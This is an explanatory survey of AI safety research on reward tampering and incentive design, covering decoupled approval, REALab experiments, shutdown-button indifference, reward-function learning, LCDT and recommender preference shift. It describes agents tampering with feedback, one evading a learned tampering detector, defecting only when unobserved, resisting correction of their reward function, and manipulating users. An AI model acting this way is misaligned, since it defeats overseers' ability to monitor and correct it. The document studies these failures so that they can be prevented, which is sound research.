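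Uesato and colleagues concede that the assumption of equal shifts is too strong for many real settings. They suggest that decoupling may still work with high probability as long as the agent rarely chooses self-aggrandizing actions. In the example, however, larger corruptions require the agent to press more rarely, because the threshold for $p$ is the difference in true approval divided by the size of the corruption. If pressing added 1,000 instead of 10, training would reinforce pressing once the agent did it more than one time in a thousand. Agents that explore at random can easily exceed that rate.

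### What the Q-learning version adds

Q-learning, the other common way to train such an agent, estimates how good each action is and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The decoupled version draws an action and a query independently, then moves the query's estimate partway toward the rating received. This change alone does not prevent tampering, even when the button shifts all ratings equally.

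Suppose the estimates favor pressing. The agent then mostly presses and asks about pressing, so the estimate for pressing stays near 10. Its occasional questions about working bring ratings of 11, so the estimate for working slowly climbs. When it overtakes the estimate for pressing, the agent switches to working and mostly asks about working. The agent is no longer pressing the button, so the ratings fall to 1, the estimate for working collapses, and the agent goes back to pressing.

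At every step, the average rating for working is 1 higher than for pressing, yet across the whole run the high ratings go mostly to pressing. The two draws are independent given the policy, but the policy changes during training and affects both. Uesato and colleagues identify this as confounding, in which a common cause makes two things correlated even though neither affects the other.

Uesato and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling, dividing each update by the probability of making that query. Actions the agent seldom asks about therefore get larger updates than those it asks about often. On average, both estimates then move at the same rate, and corruption shifts them together. They prove that, with this correction, the difference between any two estimates converges to the difference in true approval, for problems small enough to store every estimate in a table. The policy-gradient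 version needs no correction, because the gradient of a logarithm, $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, already contains the division.

The corrected algorithm favored the desired action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs from random starting estimates. The decoupled algorithm without the correction did so in 15 runs, and ordinary approval Q-learning did so in none. The uncorrected algorithm does better when the agent starts out unlikely to tamper, because the false correlation then has little chance to build up.

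Uesato and colleagues also ran a broader test on 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten states and four actions. They made the corruption larger than the true rewards and counted a run as a success if the agent earned more than 80% of the true return of the policy behind the approval signal. Decoupled policy gradients succeeded on every problem, while ordinary approval training succeeded on 35% of them. The problems were built to satisfy the assumption of equal shifts, so the result confirms the theory but doesn't show how common such corruption is.

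### The REALab test

REALab is a platform that simulates a three-dimensional world in which an agent can physically tamper with its feedback. Most simulators deliver rewards through a channel that nothing in the simulation can affect. In REALab, a number exists only as the distance between two blocks, a base block and an offset block, which Kumar and colleagues together call a register. The program that supplies feedback writes a number by placing the offset block, and the agent reads the number from the blocks' positions. If the agent has pushed or carried a block in the meantime, it reads a different number. Moving the offset block corrupts the next reading, while moving the base block corrupts every later one.

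Uesato and colleagues ran their main test on a task called Unlock Door. Small apples worth 1 point each lie in a large room, and a sensor on the floor unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first. The approval came from a neural network, not a person. The network had already learned the task from true rewards, and each rating was its estimate for the queried action minus its average estimate over all actions. It was not designed to penalize tampering, so any improvement could not come from a supervisor detecting it.

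An episode counted as tampering if the number written and the number read ever differed by more than 10. The table shows the share of episodes with tampering and the average true return for fully trained agents. Each figure is an average over two training runs, with 5,000 test episodes for each trained model.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
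| Standard RL with a learned tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard RL with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. Agents with ordinary approval mostly gathered apples, but they picked up and carried registers they passed on the way, as expected of a myopic agent, which doesn't seek out opportunities to tamper but uses those it meets. Decoupled agents passed the registers without exploiting them.

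The last row provides a baseline for the others. Its agent had a secure reward channel and nothing to gain from moving the blocks, but it still disturbed them by accident in 6% of episodes. Decoupled policy gradients had the same rate. Kumar and colleagues warn that the platform has no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the equipment working, so they recommend comparing agents against a baseline.

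Most of the drop in tampering came from moving from standard RL to ordinary approval, which reduced it from 78% to 18% or 26%. Decoupling then reduced it to 6% or 12%. Besides making the agent myopic, the first change let it learn from a network already trained to do the task well, while the standard agent had only the reward for apples. The comparison between ordinary and decoupled approval is cleaner, since those agents differ only in how they choose the query and in the correction that goes with it. For policy gradients, decoupling clearly lowered tampering, but the return rose by only 0.3, which is within the variation between training runs.

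Penalties from the tampering detector helped against accidental tampering but not against an agent that gained by evading them. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to recognize tampering from labeled episodes. They subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward when the network flagged possible tampering, and ended the episode when it estimated the probability of tampering at more than 50%. The network caught every episode in which a separate standard agent tampered. But an agent trained against it learned to spin between the two blocks and nudge each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. When the reward channel was secure, the same detector reduced accidental tampering from 6% to 2%.

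These experiments provide some evidence that decoupling works beyond the cases the theorem covers, because the corruption in REALab doesn't satisfy the assumption of equal shifts. But the evidence comes from one task. In a second task, Seek-Avoid, Uesato and colleagues used an approval network that they had trained to avoid tampering. Every approval agent then tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, compared with 68% for standard RL, and decoupling didn't reduce the rate further. Uesato and colleagues credit the approval signal for the low rates, because agents on the same task tampered often when the approval ignored tampering.

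### A baseline drawn from the agent's own policy

Farquhar and colleagues classify decoupled approval as a path-specific objective in which the feedback mechanism is the delicate state. The objective counts a candidate action's influence on the rating through the supervisor's opinion of the action, and ignores its influence through the action's physical effect on the mechanism. Decoupled approval uses what the general method calls a policy baseline, but the default policy is the agent's own, and the baseline action is a second sample from it.

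In the algorithm, $k$ is the candidate action and $a$ is the baseline. The rating reflects the supervisor's opinion of $k$, but the mechanism that delivers it is in the state that $a$ left it in. This makes the rating a nested counterfactual, which a designer normally needs a simulator to compute. Decoupled approval obtains it from a single real step, because a supervisor can give an opinion on an action that nobody carries out.

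This baseline lacks two properties preferred in the general method, including independence from the agent's current policy. Dependence on the policy can cause problems such as the cycling estimates in Q-learning, which the importance-sampling correction fixes.

The baseline is also not a trusted one, because it includes the effects of the agent's earlier habits. If the agent often tampers, the mechanism that delivers its ratings is often corrupt. This is harmless if tampering shifts all ratings equally, but not if the tampering action is self-aggrandizing and raises only its own ratings. When pressing the button raises only the ratings for pressing it, no causal path runs from the query to the mechanism, so the graphical test finds no instrumental control incentive on the mechanism. Yet training still reinforces pressing once the agent does it often enough, because the baseline then reflects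 the earlier presses. A safe default policy that never pressed the button would prevent this, but a designer would need to have such a policy and run it.

### What the method asks of the supervisor

The argument so far assumes that true approval ranks actions correctly. The supervisor needs to know which actions lead to good results many steps later, even though they don't need to recognize tampering. This limits what the agent can learn. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An agent that learned only from approval would have had no reason to play it, because the experts would have rated it poorly.

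Decoupling makes the supervisor's task harder. A supervisor can watch the results of an ordinary action, but a query concerns an action that the agent probably didn't take, so the supervisor has to imagine its results. This would be difficult for a robot's individual motor commands. Uesato and colleagues expect that supervisors would instead rate larger actions, such as moving to a goal location. These are easier to judge, but one of them may set off a long series of smaller steps that includes tampering. Myopia then offers less protection because the agent can tamper and benefit within the same action, which is a further reason to decouple.

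The ratings should also account for the agent's limitations. An action that would be excellent if the agent played perfectly afterwards may be a poor choice for an agent that is likely to make mistakes. The approval network in REALab estimated values assuming ideal later behavior, but Uesato and colleagues note that good approval should track the agent's actual policy as it changes during training. People might find it unnatural to apply a standard that keeps changing. The amount of feedback needed is another obstacle, since the agents trained for roughly 100 million steps with a network answering the queries. Earlier approval-based methods learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, so much less might be enough, but those results did not involve decoupling.

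MONA, the method of Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, also combines myopic training with far-sighted approval, and they apply it to language models. The supervisor rates the action the agent actually takes. The researchers prove that the agent has no instrumental control incentive on later states and rewards. It still has one on its present approval, so it could gain by misleading a human rater about where an action will lead. Decoupling targets only the part of this remaining incentive that depends on carrying out the action.

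A supervisor has to learn what a query proposes before rating it, and the proposal can itself be persuasive. In an Alignment Forum post on human feedback, Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out that people must observe a system's behavior before evaluating it, so the system can influence them even in a single exchange. Reading about a robot's movement differs from being in the room when it happens. But when a system writes answers, the query is the answer, and reading it may have the same effect whether or not the agent also sent it to anyone. If reading a flattering answer adds 10 to its rating, decoupled training compares 10 for that answer with 1 for the alternative, however rarely the agent flatters.

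Independent draws would not remove another problem with training on human feedback. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) argues that such training can reinforce unwanted biases, such as brand promotion or political propaganda, even when the data isn't poisoned and the model doesn't know it is being trained. A key cause is a correlation between bias and quality. If the better-written answers also promote a brand, raters who choose good writing will reward the promotion too. The rater would see both properties together in the queried answer, regardless of what the agent did in the meantime.

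## Which other designs leave a causal path out of the objective?

Decoupled approval draws two actions separately, trains the agent on one, and lets the other set the state of the feedback mechanism. Jessica Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016) had already proposed a general rule with the same two draws. Other researchers reached related designs while working on shutdown buttons, reward learning and deception. Each design scores the agent in a model where some variable doesn't respond to the agent's actions. The designs differ in which variable that is and what they replace it with.

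| Design | Influence left out | What stands in for it |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor's rule | Influence on any variable the designer picks | The variable's value under a separate draw from the agent's own policy |
| Utility indifference | Influence on a shutdown button | The assumption that nobody presses it |
| Current-reward-function optimization | Influence on the future reward function | The reward function in use now |
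| Frozen preference model | Influence on a user's preferences | A model of the user's earlier preferences |
| Counterfactual reward | Influence on the feedback that teaches the agent its reward function | The feedback that a safe policy would have produced |
| Lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) | Influence on every other agent's decisions and on the agent's own later ones | Decisions based on a fixed guess about what the agent will do |

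### Taylor's rule

Taylor formalized an idea of Chris Olah's. Let $A$ be the agent's action, $C$ the outcome it cares about, and $B$ a variable it should not profit from changing. For example, $C$ could be the reward signal and $B$ the source code of the program that computes it. If the agent currently draws its actions from a distribution $d$, then an alternative distribution $d'$ has the value

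$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}[U(C)], \quad A \sim d,\;\; A' \sim d',\;\; B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\;\; C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B))$$

The first draw, $A$, determines $B$. The second, $A'$, affects the outcome in every other way, and only $A'$ gets credit for the result. A distribution $d$ is optimal if, when $d$ determines $B$, no other distribution has a higher value. Taylor shows that an optimal distribution always exists, but it is usually hard to find and may require the agent to act at random.

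Her example is an AI that makes paperclips and has a shutdown button. Its utility depends on whether someone has pressed the button.

| Action | State of the button afterwards | Utility if unpressed | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Unpressed | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Pressed | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Pressed | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | Unpressed | 9 | 0 |

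An ordinary agent destroys the button and earns 9. Under Taylor's rule, no single action is optimal. If the AI always shuts down, the button stays unpressed, and making 10 paperclips would score higher with an unpressed button. If it always makes 10 paperclips, the button ends up pressed, and shutting down would score higher. The only solution is to choose randomly between shutting down and making 10 paperclips. When the AI makes paperclips with probability $p$, shutting down scores $10p$ and making paperclips scores $10(1-p)$. At $p = 0.5$, both score 5 and destroying the button scores 4.5.

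The AI therefore leaves the button alone, but it shuts down only when nobody has pressed the button and makes paperclips only when someone has. Its actual utility is always 0, although its score is 5.

A ten-step version of the game has the same problem. A human presses the button once the AI has made eight paperclips, and the AI can see the press. After a press, its utility is the number of steps it spends shut down. Taylor suggested that the AI might make seven paperclips half the time and eight the other half, for a score of 5. A reader pointed out that the AI could score 6 by making eight, checking the button, and continuing only if nobody had pressed it. Another calculation in the comments produced a policy in which the AI has a 5/9 chance of making paperclips until the press and otherwise shuts down immediately. This policy scores about 5.6, but its actual expected utility is about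 1.1.

Another comment describes a case where the AI has no influence on the button. A coin lands, the AI makes a paperclip or a staple, and then someone presses the button if the coin came up heads. Paperclips are valuable if the button is pressed and staples if it isn't. An AI that sees the coin should make whichever item will be valuable. But Taylor's rule draws the state of the button separately from what the AI has seen, so in the scoring model the AI can't use the coin to predict the button. If paperclips are worth slightly more, it always makes paperclips. An agent like this would also fail to react to signs that people are about to shut it down, when stopping might limit the damage.

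Pearl's nested counterfactual avoids this problem because it uses the same noise in both passes through the model. If the coin came up heads in the real world, it also comes up heads in the baseline, so the AI can prepare for the press without getting credit for causing it. But this method requires a full structural model, whereas Taylor's rule requires only the probabilities that follow from interventions.

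*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* offers a simpler alternative, which calculates as if $B$ were independent of the action. Because $B$ actually depends on the action, this still requires an assumption about how likely the agent is to take each action. Taylor warns that $B$ will be difficult to define precisely in any practical application.

### Utility indifference

Taylor compares her rule to utility indifference, a design for agents that gain nothing by causing or preventing their own shutdown. The 2015 paper *Corrigibility* analyzes the standard version. The agent has a normal utility $U_N$, which applies as long as nobody presses the button, and a shutdown utility $U_S$, which applies after a press and rewards switching off. The designer adds a correction to the shutdown utility:

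$$c(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid a, \text{no press}] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid a, \text{press}]$$

The correction compensates the agent for what it expects to lose when someone presses the button. If action $a$ leads to a press with probability $p$, the agent's expected utility is

$$(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid a, \text{no press}] + p\,\big(\mathbb{E}[U_S \mid a, \text{press}] + c(a)\big) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid a, \text{no press}]$$

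The probability $p$ cancels, so the agent plans as though nobody will press the button. After a press, the agent can no longer change the correction, so it can increase its utility only by doing well on $U_S$, which means shutting down.

The same cancellation means the agent has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose it expects to earn 10 from undisturbed work, and replacing the button's dead battery would reduce that by 0.1. It scores 9.9 if it replaces the battery and 10 if it doesn't, so it leaves the button dead. It also has no reason to sabotage a working button if doing so would lower its score by 0.1. But if it could earn an extra 0.2 by using the button's wiring for something else, it would take the button apart. Someone else therefore has to maintain the button and keep it out of the way of the agent's work.

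In a chapter written with Everitt, Carey studies shutdown more broadly, using causal influence diagrams called shutdown games. A shutdown button can fail to protect people because the AI system avoids being shut down, influences whether a human gives the instruction, or has made copies of itself that continue to act. Carey shows that the system will not harm its overseer if it is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant. Utility indifference removes the agent's gain from influencing the instruction, but it gives the agent no reason to help the overseer stay vigilant. The agent gains nothing from a warning that leads to a timely shutdown, so it would not give one if doing so reduced its utility even slightly. Whether the agent leaves copies running depends on how well the designer wrote $U_S$.

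### Keeping the current reward function

The reward function is another target for an agent that wants more reward. It is usually a program on a nearby computer, and an agent that can reach the program might edit it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, trace one remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing agents that could rewrite all of their own code. His agents evaluate possible futures with the reward function they have now. If $\Theta_t$ is the reward function at time $t$ and $S_t$ the state of the world, the objective at time $k$ changes as follows:

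$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\, \Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\, \Theta_k)$$

The agent gets no credit for installing a program that always reports the maximum reward, because the new program plays no part in the evaluation.

The agent may still care about its future reward function because that function will guide its later actions. An agent that plans for this has a reason to protect its current function, even from its users. Everitt and colleagues contrast this agent with one that plans as though the current function will guide all its later actions. The second agent also ignores the path from its action through the future reward function to its own later behavior.

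A small grid illustrates the difference. The agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent passes the user, who corrects the function. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary agent makes the function reward both rocks and diamonds and then collects both. An agent that plans for changes to its reward function avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that ignores such changes passes the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds. But it has no reason to seek the user out, so the correction depends on the user standing along its route.

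The agent that protects its reward function guards against accidents but resists correction. The agent that ignores changes accepts correction, but it may spend time moving rocks into the goal area and later have to clear them out. Everitt and colleagues also show that the argument for ignoring changes requires two assumptions. The reward function may affect the world only through the agent's actions, and its output must depend only on the state of the world. The first assumption would fail if other parties could read the function, because an agent might then rewrite its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate.

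Keeping the reward function fixed also doesn't stop an agent from feeding that function false information. For example, a self-driving car might exploit a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward should depend on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. The agent could then gain by corrupting the model that produces those beliefs, which Everitt and colleagues prevent in the same way, by evaluating the future with the current model. Basing the reward on beliefs works only if the reward function can interpret them correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has done the task.

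Designers can apply the same idea to a person's preferences by freezing a model of them. *Agent Incentives* redesigns a recommender to maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of the user's actual clicks. Posts can still change the user's opinions, but the change no longer affects the reward. The model becomes outdated as the user's opinions change for ordinary reasons. If designers update it using recent behavior, the new model will include any changes that earlier recommendations caused. The recommender has no incentive to cause those changes at any single step, but its objective doesn't reverse them either.

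*Counterfactual control incentives* examines another difficulty with replacing one variable with its original value while leaving all the others as they are. The calculation makes sense when the variables are independent. Otherwise, it may combine an old value of one variable with a new value of another that would never occur together. In the paper's example, an AI picks opponents for someone playing a game, and the player learns about the game from the match.

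### Learning what the reward would have been

An agent with a frozen reward function doesn't plan for the possibility that its users will improve the function. A learning agent can, but it may then try to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a reward function. Being a banker gives a reward of 10, and being a doctor gives 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the easier goal by asking the mother.

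Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward function it expects to learn. An agent with a riggable process may accept a guaranteed loss to steer the process. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's score by 1 point under either career's reward function. The child still asks her, because doing so scores 9 and asking the father scores 1.

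Keeping the expected reward function constant isn't enough. In another example, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the rewards but not the sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. The chance of being rewarded for a white victory is one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But the agent has good reason to make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

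The stronger property is that the process should be uninfluenceable, meaning that the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not change. If $h$ is everything the agent has done and observed, and $\mu$ is a possible environment, then

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The agent's actions affect what it knows about $\mu$, but not which reward function goes with each $\mu$. Asking a parent is uninfluenceable if both parents are certain to agree, because either parent's answer then reveals the same fact.

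Armstrong and colleagues show how to turn any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. Suppose an agent's instructions are to maximize whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write its own. If the instructions instead refer to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, writing in it achieves nothing. The general method picks a default policy $\pi$ and uses the reward function that the agent would have learned by following it:

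$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h)$$

One design leaves out the path from the agent's action through the learning process to the reward function, but still counts the agent's effect on the world. The counterfactual oracle applies the same idea to a question-answering system. The system is rewarded only for how accurate its answer would be if nobody read it, so it gains nothing from an answer that comes true because people read it.

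The researchers tested the method in a gridworld version of the career example, with money in one square and a stethoscope in another. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and the mother is farther away than the father. The default policy is to ask the mother, so her answer defines the correct reward. The researchers trained each agent 1,000 times with Q-learning. The table gives the value of the best policy for each agent.

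| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner, by its own estimate | Ordinary learner, correct reward | Counterfactual learner, correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both agree, answer unknown | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary learner walks to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, because its reward function changes only when it hears the answer. In the second, it avoids both parents, because an agent that hasn't asked gets half credit for the money. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, and then often pursues the wrong career. The counterfactual learner avoids all three mistakes, but the comparison favors it, because the default policy that defines its objective also defines the correct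 reward. The results show that ordinary learners can behave badly, but they don't test whether the default policy picks out a good reward function.

Everitt and colleagues analyze the same design with a causal influence diagram and find that one incentive remains. The agent may try to make the actual feedback reveal more about what the feedback would have been under the safe policy. This is usually welcome because it leads the agent to learn about its task, but it could also lead the agent to interrogate a user by force.

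A more practical drawback is that the agent may ignore a real correction. If a user changes the reward function after the agent does something alarming, the agent has no reason to adopt the new one, because the safe policy would not have prompted the change. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, so that the agent learns counterfactually but plans as though its current learning process will stay in place. It would then not resist users replacing that process. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent".

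### Ignoring every other agent

All of these designs need someone to name the variable that the agent should not exploit. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger instead had their agent ignore its influence on everyone, to prevent deception without having to define it. Deceiving people usually helps an agent because it changes what they do, so an agent that believes it can't change what they do has no motive to deceive them.

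Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action with the best causal consequences. Lonely CDT (LCDT) does the same in an altered model, where the agent cuts the last arrow on every path from its action to another agent's decision. These other agents include people, other AI systems and the agent itself at later times. In the altered model, their decisions respond to a fixed prior about the agent's action instead of the action itself. For example, if the prior gives a 10% chance that the agent will shout, the bystanders in the model react to a 10% chance of a shout, even when the agent is working out what would happen if it did shout. The agent makes the cuts only when it decides, so it can still learn from an accurate model in which its actions affect people.

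Shimi and Hubinger tested the rule on paper with simple decision problems. In one, an agent passes through training, where an overseer watches, and then deployment, where nobody does. The agent can't tell which stage it is in. Defecting in training earns 1 point and ends the game, while defecting in deployment earns 4. Cooperating earns nothing, but in training it lets the agent continue. With one step in each stage, an agent that always defects earns 1. It could average about 1.56 by defecting with probability 5/8, because it would sometimes get through training and then defect in deployment. An LCDT agent sees no way to influence the overseer's decision, so it always defects. Shimi and Hubinger want this result because developers then see the defection during training and can correct it.

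In the other problem, the agent earns points in each round for copying a human's choice. If it fails in every early round, the human in the last round copies the agent, which earns the agent more points than it gave up. Otherwise, the last human chooses at random. A CDT agent therefore fails the early rounds on purpose. An LCDT agent ignores its effect on the last human, so it copies correctly in all the early rounds and can only guess in the last one.

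LCDT severely limits what an agent can do. An LCDT agent has no reason to ask someone to open a door. If its reward is a person's approval, it scores all answers the same, as in the number-reporting game where Sahbane and colleagues' agent failed. In a comment on the post, Koen Holtman notes that any reinforcement learning agent with a human-generated reward would have this problem. He expects better results when a sensor supplies the reward and people are only bystanders, because the agent would then lose much of its incentive to manipulate them.

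Shimi and Hubinger propose using LCDT agents mainly as simulators. Their main example is HCH, an idealized process in which a person answers questions with the help of simulated people, who can consult further simulated people. The agent's utility is how closely its output matches the answer it predicts HCH would give. The agent can match HCH without influencing it, so cutting the causal links doesn't hurt its performance. A CDT agent might also try to make HCH easier to predict, but an LCDT agent would have no reason to.

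The guarantee depends on the agent's model labeling people as agents. If the model represents a person as a collection of parts, none of which is an agent, LCDT cuts none of the causal links to that person, and the agent can manipulate them freely. Shimi and Hubinger hope that learned models will contain a natural concept of an agent, but they have no way to ensure it.

One reader also objected that an agent can leave people's decisions alone and still change what those decisions accomplish. Suppose someone has to choose between two buttons and the agent swaps the wiring without their knowledge. The agent believes it has not influenced the choice, but it has controlled the outcome. Shimi replied that developers could catch the swap in training, because the agent doesn't expect the person to react and so has no reason to hide it. The reader agreed that the agent wouldn't try to hide the swap,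 but said it would have no reason to reveal it either, so developers might correct only the swaps they notice.

Joe Collman argued that the altered model can contradict itself. Suppose an LCDT agent considers burning a kite that someone is flying. In its model, the kite is almost certainly gone, but the person will probably keep flying it, because the agent can't have changed their options. Hubinger accepted this, arguing that the contradictions appear only when the agent makes a decision and don't affect its learning, and asked what harm they would do. Holtman added that a causal model with cut arrows always produces a score, so the calculation won't break down. The person in the model would go through the motions of flying an invisible kite. But Holtman worried that scores from such strange situations might lead to ineffective or dangerous actions.

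Holtman's own approach, counterfactual planning, changes a different part of the model. Like an LCDT agent, his agent finds the best action in a deliberately inaccurate "planning world" and then carries it out in the real one. But in his main examples, the planning world changes only the software running on the agent's computer, not the physical surroundings. He considers this more plausible than a world full of people who don't react to what happens around them. He also warns that deception can still be the best strategy within a planning world.

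Collman next objected that an LCDT agent could cause harmful side effects. It would delete itself to free up disk space, because it assumes that its future self will produce the same output anyway. More generally, it would accept any amount of harm to other agents for a tiny gain elsewhere, as long as the harm came about through their decisions. Hubinger replied that LCDT is meant to ensure that an agent is never deceptive, not that it is safe. An agent that would delete itself in deployment would also do so in training, and developers could adjust it until it stopped. Collman doubted that they would find an objective that makes the agent behave acceptably, since almost any goal has side effects on people. Hubinger again proposed having the agent imitate HCH, which would not delete itself.

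This led to the objection Hubinger took most seriously. To predict HCH accurately, the agent has to simulate people, and the simulation may contain parts that count as agents. An LCDT agent would then ignore its influence through those parts, so it would misjudge the effects of adjusting its own simulation. Hubinger suggested that the agent might find a way to simulate people without creating anything that counts as an agent, which could even be safer, but he conceded that there might be no efficient way to do this. Collman doubted that it was possible even in principle. A perfect simulation of a person behaves exactly as the person does, so a test that didn't classify the simulation as an agent might not classify the person as one either.

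## Do recommender systems trained this way stop shifting their users' preferences?

In the one recommender test Farquhar and colleagues ran, path-specific objectives slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences. They took the simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which examines how a recommender that learns only to predict clicks can end up changing its users. The paper uses "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs.

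### How selection reveals a hidden incentive

Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is present if some behavior would improve performance, and hidden if the learner would not pick up that behavior even with unlimited capacity and training. A recommender that learns only from its error on the current click has a hidden incentive to change its users, because the benefit arrives later and no update connects it to the recommendation that caused it.

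A second layer of training can reveal the incentive to change users. In population-based training, many learners train in parallel, and at regular intervals the algorithm replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%. Suppose one learner's recommendations happen to make its users more predictable. Its own updates don't reward this, but it is more accurate by the end of the interval, so the algorithm copies it. Selection therefore favors learners that change their users, even though the performance measure is the same as before.

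Krueger and colleagues isolated the effect in a game that an agent plays against its own previous move. By cooperating, the agent loses 0.5 points now and gains 1 point in the next round. Cooperation is the unwanted behavior here because the agent gives up reward now to change the situation it will face later. An agent that maximizes only its immediate reward should always defect, and ordinary training produced agents that did. Under population-based training, agents in large populations often learned to cooperate, especially when the algorithm ranked the agents at short intervals.

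This happened even when the algorithm ranked the agents after every step. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, so it is receiving the benefit when the algorithm ranks it. Q-learning, which has no population of agents, picked up the same correlation and mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but only from a starting point that Krueger and colleagues chose to favor cooperation. The same kind of confounding kept the uncorrected version of decoupled Q-learning pressing its button.

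### The simulated platform

The simulated platform has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a loyalty, which determines how often it visits, and a level of interest in each article type. At every step the simulator draws a user, the recommender puts one article type at the top of the page, and the user clicks on an article. If a user of type $x$ sees article type $\hat y$ at the top, two numbers then change:

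$$g_x \leftarrow g_x + 0.03\,W_{x,\hat y}, \qquad W_{x,\hat y} \leftarrow W_{x,\hat y} + 0.003$$

Here $g_x$ is the type's loyalty and $W_{x,\hat y}$ is its interest in the article. The chance that a type visits next is proportional to $e^{g_x}$. The first update represents people staying with a service that suits them. The second represents the illusory truth effect, in which repeated exposure makes a claim seem more credible. The simulator then rescales the type's interests to make their squares sum to 1, so growing interest in one topic reduces interest in the others.

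These small updates add up quickly. A user type that is equally interested in all ten topics has an interest of 0.32 in each. If it sees the same topic 300 times, its interest in that topic rises to about 0.84 and its interest in each of the others falls to about 0.18. Its loyalty rises by about 5.6, which makes it roughly 280 times as likely to visit as a type whose loyalty hasn't changed.

Krueger and colleagues trained 20 small neural networks on 20 copies of this platform and ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without. Population-based training made the networks accurate sooner. It also made the visitors' interests and the mix of visitors change faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the visitors were typically all of one type.

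An accurate recommender shows people the same topics repeatedly, so some of the extra shift could reflect higher accuracy. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared learners at equal accuracy. Population-based training produced more shift than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below it. They stress that the environment was designed so that users change, and the experiment therefore shows only that selection can increase the change. The pattern also appeared only when users' loyalty changed faster than their interests.

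### Swapping learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. If a learner makes its users more predictable, the next learner gets the benefit, so a rival's rank rises instead of its own. In the game against a previous move, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in small populations that the algorithm ranked very often, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

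Swapping did not work for the recommender. The 20 user populations started out identical but diverged as they saw different recommendations, so a good choice for one could be a poor choice for the next. Swapping mainly slowed learning when population-based training was not used, and when it was, swapping had no significant effect on how fast or how far users changed.

Farquhar and colleagues interpret context swapping as a restricted form of their policy baseline, because it tests each learner on users whom other learners have shaped. They point out two differences. A learner eventually returns to copies it has visited before, so its incentive to shift users' preferences weakens but does not disappear. The copies also drift apart over the whole run, whereas a proper baseline would start from the current situation at each decision.

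### The path-specific recommender

For their own test, Farquhar and colleagues kept the ten user types, ten article types and 20 environments. They ran 2,000 steps with a ranking every 10 steps, and repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. To save time, they had each recommender make ten recommendations per step. Users clicked on a recommended article with a probability equal to their interest in it, and each click earned a reward of 1.

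Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, on the view that a service may try to win loyalty by being good but should not try to change what people like. The individual networks already ignored the future, so the incentive to change users came from the ranking, and the researchers applied the path-specific objective there. They scored each network as though its users had the interests supplied by one of the three baselines, so a network got no credit for making its users more predictable.

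All three baselines slowed the drift in interests, and the policy baseline, which simulates random recommendations, did slightly better than the others. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and training took less than 15% longer. Loyalty changed about as fast as before, as intended, since the objective was meant to protect only interests. Farquhar and colleagues plot the drift but do not state how large the reduction was.

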